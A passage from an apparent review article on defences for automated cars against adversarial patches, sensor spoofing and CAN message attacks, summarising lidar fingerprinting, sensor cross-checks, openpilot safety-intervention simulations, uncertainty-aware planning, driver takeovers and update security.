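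*A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* describes a new lidar chip that randomly varies the properties of each pulse and is designed to accept only echoes of its own pulses. The chip's designers assume that an attacker may know how the defence works but not the next random choice, which is sensible because anyone can buy the chip and take it apart. Carmakers cannot add the chip through a software update, so it would mainly protect new cars.

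### Computing power and reaction time

Adversarial training fits easily into a car because it adds no computing time. AdROD's on-demand version met the 100-millisecond deadline on the Jetson, although in a full driving system it would have to share that computer with other software. AD² is probably fast enough too, but its time of 0.16 milliseconds was measured on a workstation card, which does not establish its speed in a car. PAD and ObjectSeeker are far too slow for braking or steering.

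The exposure check took 109 milliseconds in an unoptimised prototype, longer than the whole deadline. Comparing the brightness of three exposures is a simple calculation, so a version built into the camera's hardware could be much faster.

PatchCleanser runs the classifier between 36 and 666 times for each sign. To keep up with a camera recording 30 frames a second, each run would have to take less than a millisecond, even if only 36 were needed. Displaying a speed limit is less urgent than braking, however, and a system that could spend a full second on each sign would have 1.5 milliseconds per run even if all 666 were needed. Certified defences may therefore be practical for sign displays well before emergency braking.

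Most of the evidence still comes from images. Saxena and colleagues used digital patches on cropped signs, and the vision-language experiment used photographs. Zheng and colleagues added printed patches, but they mainly studied pedestrian detection and did not test a vehicle's response. Sahu and colleagues drove a simulated car under attack but tested their detector on saved frames, without connecting it to the controls. AdROD has the strongest driving evidence, from outdoor tests and closed-loop simulation. None of these experiments tested a defence in a production car, although some lidars on sale already use random timing.

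## Defences in the vehicle's design and operation

Even AdROD let a few printed patches through outdoors. A car therefore also needs measures that limit the harm after its perception model makes a mistake. Some check the model's output before it reaches the brakes or steering, while others rely on a separate sensor or on the driver. An attacker who knows how such a measure works may be able to bypass it or trigger it deliberately.

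### Comparing one sensor with another

Adding radar to a camera does not necessarily protect a vehicle from errors in the camera image. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, disturbed the recorded input of five camera-radar models, one sensor at a time. Blurred or distorted images made both object detection and distance estimates much worse, even though the radar data was intact. Disturbing the radar data had much less effect. The models take most of their information from the camera image and filter the sparse radar points heavily, so correct radar data could not make up for a bad image.

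A cross-check keeps the two estimates separate and raises an alarm when, for example,

|camera distance − radar distance| > limit.

Checking one source of data against another works only if an attacker cannot falsify both at once. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) makes this point about comparing messages from other vehicles with data from a car's own sensors. It suggests using sensors that an attacker would have to fool in different ways, or hardware that proves nobody has tampered with a sensor's output. The hardware would not stop a printed patch, because the camera's output would be an accurate image of the patch.

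Designers also have to decide how the car responds when its two sensors disagree. If it always acts on the shorter distance, a false object detected by either sensor can make it brake. If it brakes only when both sensors agree, deceiving one of them is enough to prevent braking, which is the same weakness SMIRK has.

### Plausibility checks

A car can also compare a reported value with what physics leads it to expect. In the emergency-braking simulation by Berdich and Groza, the alarm adds up the differences over time:

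S = max(0, previous S + |reported value − expected value| − b),

where b allows for ordinary error. The alarm goes off when S passes a threshold.

For the distance to a pedestrian, b and the threshold are both set to 2 metres. An error of 3 metres sets off the alarm at the third reading, but an error of 1.9 metres never does.

The check on braking requests failed because it compared the request with how quickly the car was actually slowing. When the attacker replaced the request with zero, the car kept its speed, so the false request matched the car's movement. The computer that sent the original request could detect that the car was not slowing, but the computer that controls the brakes would still be unable to identify the genuine request.

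Checks on how an object looks and moves have a similar weakness if the attacker controls both. *FlyTrap* (2025), an attack on camera systems that follow a moving target, evaded several such checks because its designers optimised the pattern to stay consistent across space and time. The GPS rule in the CARLA tests does not have this weakness against a printed patch.

### Safety cages and limits on the controls

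In one version of SMIRK, the driver has to take over when the safety cage rejects an unfamiliar image. Borg and colleagues also suggest a dashboard light that shows whether SMIRK is ready to intervene.

An attacker could force repeated handovers by showing the cage unfamiliar but harmless objects. An attacker with a copy of the autoencoder could instead add its reconstruction error to the attack loss and search for a pattern that the cage accepts. The developers tested neither attack.

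Simpler rules can limit how the car reacts to a doubtful detection. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) simulated cruise control and emergency braking that relied on lidar. To mimic the effects of lidar attacks, they inserted errors directly into the list of detected objects. On a highway, a false obstacle triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of runs. When the vehicle ahead disappeared from the detections for more than 0.4 seconds, 27.3% of runs ended in a collision.

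| Rule | Benefit | Cost or remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Brake hard only after three frames in a row with the obstacle | 63.7% fewer false emergency stops | A longer-lasting false obstacle still works, and real emergency braking starts slightly later |
| Limit how quickly braking can change | Ended repeated braking and accelerating in 78.5% of affected runs | May slow the build-up of braking in a real emergency |
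| Slow down when detections become unstable | Highway collisions fell from 27.3% to 9.4% | Journeys took 6.8% longer, and an attacker can slow the car by making detections flicker |

With all three rules active, collisions fell by 68.9% across all the situations, and false emergency stops by 54.1%.

openpilot also limits the commands it sends to the car, to 2 m/s² of acceleration and 3.5 m/s² of braking. These limits prevent sudden manoeuvres, but the Dirty Road Patch and the corrupted-command attacks both worked within limits of this kind. They also prevent hard braking in an emergency. From 80 km/h, a car braking at 3.5 m/s² needs about 70 metres to stop, while one braking at 9.8 m/s² needs about 25. A car with such limits therefore needs a separate emergency-braking system that can exceed them.

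### Which interventions helped openpilot

*Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* tested several of these measures together. The researchers ran openpilot 0.9.7 in a simulator, in six situations where the car approached slower traffic at 80 km/h. They changed the model's output directly, by amounts based on earlier patch attacks, rather than putting patches in front of the camera. The study therefore tests the safeguards, not whether a patch would fool this version of openpilot.

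One attack made the vehicle ahead seem farther away, another changed the curve the car was meant to follow, and a third did both. The simulated driver braked or steered 2.5 seconds after a warning or an obvious problem. For each attack, the table shows the share of about 120 runs in which each combination prevented an accident.

| Active safeguards | Distance attack | Steering attack | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
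| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Driver | 40.0% | 48.3% | 69.2% |
| Driver and command limits | 45.0% | 45.8% | 38.3% |
| Driver, limits, and emergency braking using the attacked data | 50.8% | 47.3% | 50.0% |
| Driver, limits, and emergency braking with its own sensor | 100% | 53.3% | 51.7% |
| Emergency braking alone, using the attacked data | 19.2% | 40.0% | 25.8% |
| Emergency braking alone, with its own sensor | 100% | 40.8% | 41.7% |

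Giving emergency braking its own sensor made the largest difference, raising its success rate against the distance attack from 19.2% to 100%. This was partly because the simulated system was designed to brake early. At 80 km/h, it started braking almost six seconds before a predicted collision, while the system that Ganiuly and colleagues tested waited until 1.2 seconds before. The result also depends on the attack. In the earlier study of altered camera frames, where the car approached gradually, a similar braking design with its own camera still failed in almost half the runs.

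Emergency braking also prevented about 40% of the accidents in the steering attack, although it cannot steer. The car had been accelerating towards the vehicle ahead, and braking stopped it before it left the lane, but the system would not have braked on an empty road.

The safeguards interfered with each other when the attack affected both distance and steering. The driver alone prevented 69.2% of accidents, but with emergency braking and command limits added, the rate fell to 50% or 51.7%. The researchers explain that emergency braking had priority and overrode the driver, who might have steered back into the lane. But the command limits, or the way the simulation combined them with the driver's actions, probably caused much of the conflict too, because the driver and the limits together prevented only 38.3% of accidents, and adding emergency braking raised that rate. No test combined the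 driver with emergency braking but without the limits, which would have separated the two effects.

The researchers also tried a neural network that took over the controls when its commands differed too much from openpilot's. They gave it accurate sensor data, unaffected by the attack. Under the distance attack, the network prevented nearly all forward collisions, but it drove the car out of its lane or into a vehicle beside it in 65.8% of runs. An attacker could cause an accident just by triggering such a backup.

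Slippery roads made the safeguards less effective. Against the steering attack, the driver, limits and emergency braking based on the attacked data together had a success rate of 47.3%, which fell to 18.3% when friction was reduced by 75%, as on ice. Even without an attack, openpilot had accidents in 12 of 120 runs, ten of them when the vehicle ahead braked suddenly to a stop.

### Planning with the model's uncertainty

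In 2021, Jiao and colleagues tried to make openpilot's lane centring more cautious when its lane model had low confidence. The system switched to a different way of planning when confidence fell near the Dirty Road Patch.

The software first estimated how far each point on a lane line might be from its detected position:

total variance = data variance + model variance.

The network predicted the data variance, which comes from noise in the image. To estimate the model variance, the software ran the network 20 times with different parts randomly switched off and measured how much the answers differed. It then moved both lane lines inwards by the size of the uncertainty, which grew with distance, so the area considered safe narrowed ahead of the car. The new path was

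c × original path + (1 − c) × cautious path,

where c is the model's confidence. The software also reused the most confident result from the last seven frames, and braked if the car was going too fast.

In a simulator at 72 km/h, the patches moved the car 0.8 to 1.2 metres sideways with the original system but only 0.1 to 0.4 metres with the modified one. The modification reduced the deviation by 55% to 90%, depending on the patch, and kept the car in its lane. On recorded highway images, it reduced the deviation by about 67%.

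The defence starts only when the model's confidence falls, and nobody had designed the patches to keep confidence high. An attacker who knew about the defence could look for a pattern that bends the predicted lane lines without lowering confidence. Reusing the most confident frame might then preserve the distorted lines. An attacker who only wanted to cause braking could use a pattern that lowers confidence. Jiao and colleagues found that confidence stayed fairly stable without an effective attack, but did not report how often worn or dirty roads would trigger the brakes.

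The original method does not suit later versions of openpilot, which plan without lane lines. In the version described in *openpilot 0.9.7*, the model directly predicts the curve to drive. Researchers have applied the idea to end-to-end models. *SUPER-AD* (2025) passes the uncertainty in a model's perception of the road to the path planner, which helps keep the car on the road in uncertain conditions.

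*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) describes software that uses past errors to learn which real situations could have produced a given reading, then acts on the most dangerous one. If the camera reports a van at 30 metres and past errors suggest it could be anywhere from 22 to 35 metres away, cruise control acts as if it were at 22. In simulation, this kept the car safe in 33 of 45 situations that had been unsafe, and journeys took 2.8% longer on average. The errors in the study came from rain, fog and similar conditions, and an attack could produce an error outside the range the software has learned.

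*System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline* (2024) found that planning that accounts for uncertainty can make a system more robust. But it says that even a tracker that accounts for uncertainty may not recover when the detector is wrong.

### Handing control to the driver

Driver-monitoring systems use a camera or sensors in the steering wheel to judge whether the driver is paying attention. Their value depends on how much a quick reaction helps. In the openpilot simulations of the steering attack, a driver who reacted within one second prevented 77.5% of accidents, while one who took 3.5 seconds prevented 40%. Reacting quickly helped less in the distance attack, where the rates were 53.3% and 41.7%.

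Real takeovers are less orderly than simulated ones. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) analysed 6,206 takeovers on ordinary roads, with both openpilot and factory-fitted systems. In 65.6% of those that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system switched off. Many drivers therefore noticed a problem or disagreed with the system before it handed over control.

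In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when assistance ended. In 78.5% of these cases, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before it. When the driver braked, the danger peaked about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off. Emergency braking should therefore stay active after a handover. These results don't mean that taking over made matters worse, because the gap was already shrinking and braking takes time to work.

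None of these takeovers involved a known attack. An attacker who can force a handover can also choose when it happens, for instance as the car enters a bend. Repeated false requests could lead drivers to ignore the warning or turn the feature off.

### When the safe response is the target

An automated car under attack can be unsafe whether it stops or keeps driving. *Human Driver Temperament and the Safety Impact of a C-V2X Denial-of-Service Flooding* (2026) simulates an attacker who floods a junction with junk radio messages, so that connected automated cars stop receiving data from the traffic lights. The cars then either make a controlled stop or continue using only their own sensors, which in the simulation cannot detect that the light is red. An attacker who knows which response the designers chose can plan to exploit its weakness.

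Other road users can exploit a vehicle's caution without any equipment. Wan and colleagues mention Waymo cars that had trouble pulling away from stop signs because passing drivers took advantage of the cars' cautious driving.

A driving system's caution can cause problems even when no attacker exploits it. Sahu and colleagues found that attacks did less harm to InterFuser, a driving model with a safety controller, than to TransFuser. But without an attack, InterFuser drove so slowly and stopped so often that it ran out of time after completing 74% of the route.

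A planner can reduce needless braking by reacting only to objects close enough to pose a threat. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) describes an attack on cars that share sensor data. A false vehicle that seemed to cut in made the victim car slow to 18 km/h. When the false vehicle appeared farther ahead, the planner did not treat it as a threat and the car kept its speed.

A graded response also gives an attacker less to gain from a false alarm. *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a system that calculates a risk score between 0 and 1 and gradually shifts the controls towards a safer action as the score rises. The driver can always overrule the system. This design could avoid some of the conflict in the openpilot simulations, although a driver who overrules a correct alarm loses the system's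 protection.

### Protecting software, design files and messages

With secure boot, permanent code in a chip checks the digital signature on the first program before running it, and each program then checks the next. This keeps altered software from starting unless someone interferes with the checks themselves, as the Berlin team did with Tesla's Autopilot computer.

Encrypting the model's files protects the weights from copying, but the car needs the key to run the model. Giving each car a different key would stop an attacker from using a key extracted from one car to decrypt another car's files. However, an attacker who decrypted one copy would still have the weights used in every car with that software version.

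Suppliers and employees can leak design files without taking any hardware apart. Borg and colleagues describe a fictional supplier where only trained staff can use the sensitive driving data, and a log records who used it, when, where and why. These controls are meant to protect the privacy of people in the images, but similar logs of access to weights and thresholds could help a company trace a leak. Logs of changes to training data could also help it investigate a suspected backdoor.

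Authenticated messages make it harder for a compromised computer to impersonate another on the vehicle's network. The sender calculates a short code from a secret key, the message and a counter:

code = MAC(key, message, counter).

The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the codes differ. The counter is meant to stop an attacker from recording a genuine message and resending it later.

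An ordinary CAN message carries only 64 bits of data, which leaves little room for either. Berdich and Groza report that the industry's standard profiles use 8, 4 or no bits for the counter. They calculate that a repeated message would match an 8-bit counter one time in 256 and a 4-bit counter one time in 16. In their simulation, random false braking requests still caused a collision at 39 km/h when one in 16 got through, but the car stopped in time when one in 256 did.

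They recommend counters of 32 or 64 bits, which require a newer version of CAN with larger messages. Their odds are for a receiver that has only the bits in the message. A receiver that keeps a longer counter of its own and includes it in the calculation would reject many more repeated messages.

Authentication does not stop an attacker from blocking messages or deceiving the camera that sends them. Berdich and Groza add that cryptography may require too much computation for some of a car's smaller computers, and suggest a plausibility check as a weaker alternative that requires less.

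### Disclosure, monitoring and updates

Researchers who find a weakness need someone to report it to. Borg and colleagues want SMIRK's supplier to share information about vulnerabilities openly with the carmaker and the wider industry. Disclosure helps other companies fix the same fault but also informs attackers, so its timing matters. A manufacturer can fix some software within weeks, but a weakness in a chip may last as long as the car.

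Attack papers seldom record how manufacturers responded, and the known cases differ. After the CAN XL study, one equipment maker fixed its product. The traffic-sign researchers agreed not to name the cars they tested, so owners of the vulnerable model cannot identify it. The Berlin team also succeeded against Tesla's next Autopilot computer, but Tesla had already introduced that computer when the team presented its first attack, so the result is little evidence of how the company responds to disclosure. comma.ai has removed the lane-line planning that the Dirty Road Patch exploited, but its release notes describe the changes as driving improvements, not as a security fix.

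Software updates can fix flaws across a whole fleet, but attackers can also exploit the update process. Digital signatures let a car reject altered software. Signatures on the car's software do not protect an owner who installs a malicious program on another device, and *Risk Assessment and Threat Modeling for safe autonomous driving technology* (2025) lists fake update notices that trick people into installing malware.

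Borg and colleagues point out that adding a few training images can change an AI model's outputs for unrelated images. A manufacturer that retrains a model to resist one adversarial patch therefore has to test everything else again, and may need new approval. Ordinary software fixes often avoid such side effects.

Monitoring can show where a fix is needed. A planned version of SMIRK would store camera images, radar data and its own decisions, and upload them every night. The supplier could find missed pedestrians by looking for moments when the driver braked and SMIRK did not. To find needless braking, the supplier would need drivers to report it, for instance with a button. Several reports from the same place might reveal a patch on the road or a sign.

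A later version would also retrain its model in each car overnight and share the resulting updates with the fleet. That could speed up corrections, but an attacker might influence the model by repeatedly staging misleading scenes in front of these cars, without entering the company's network.
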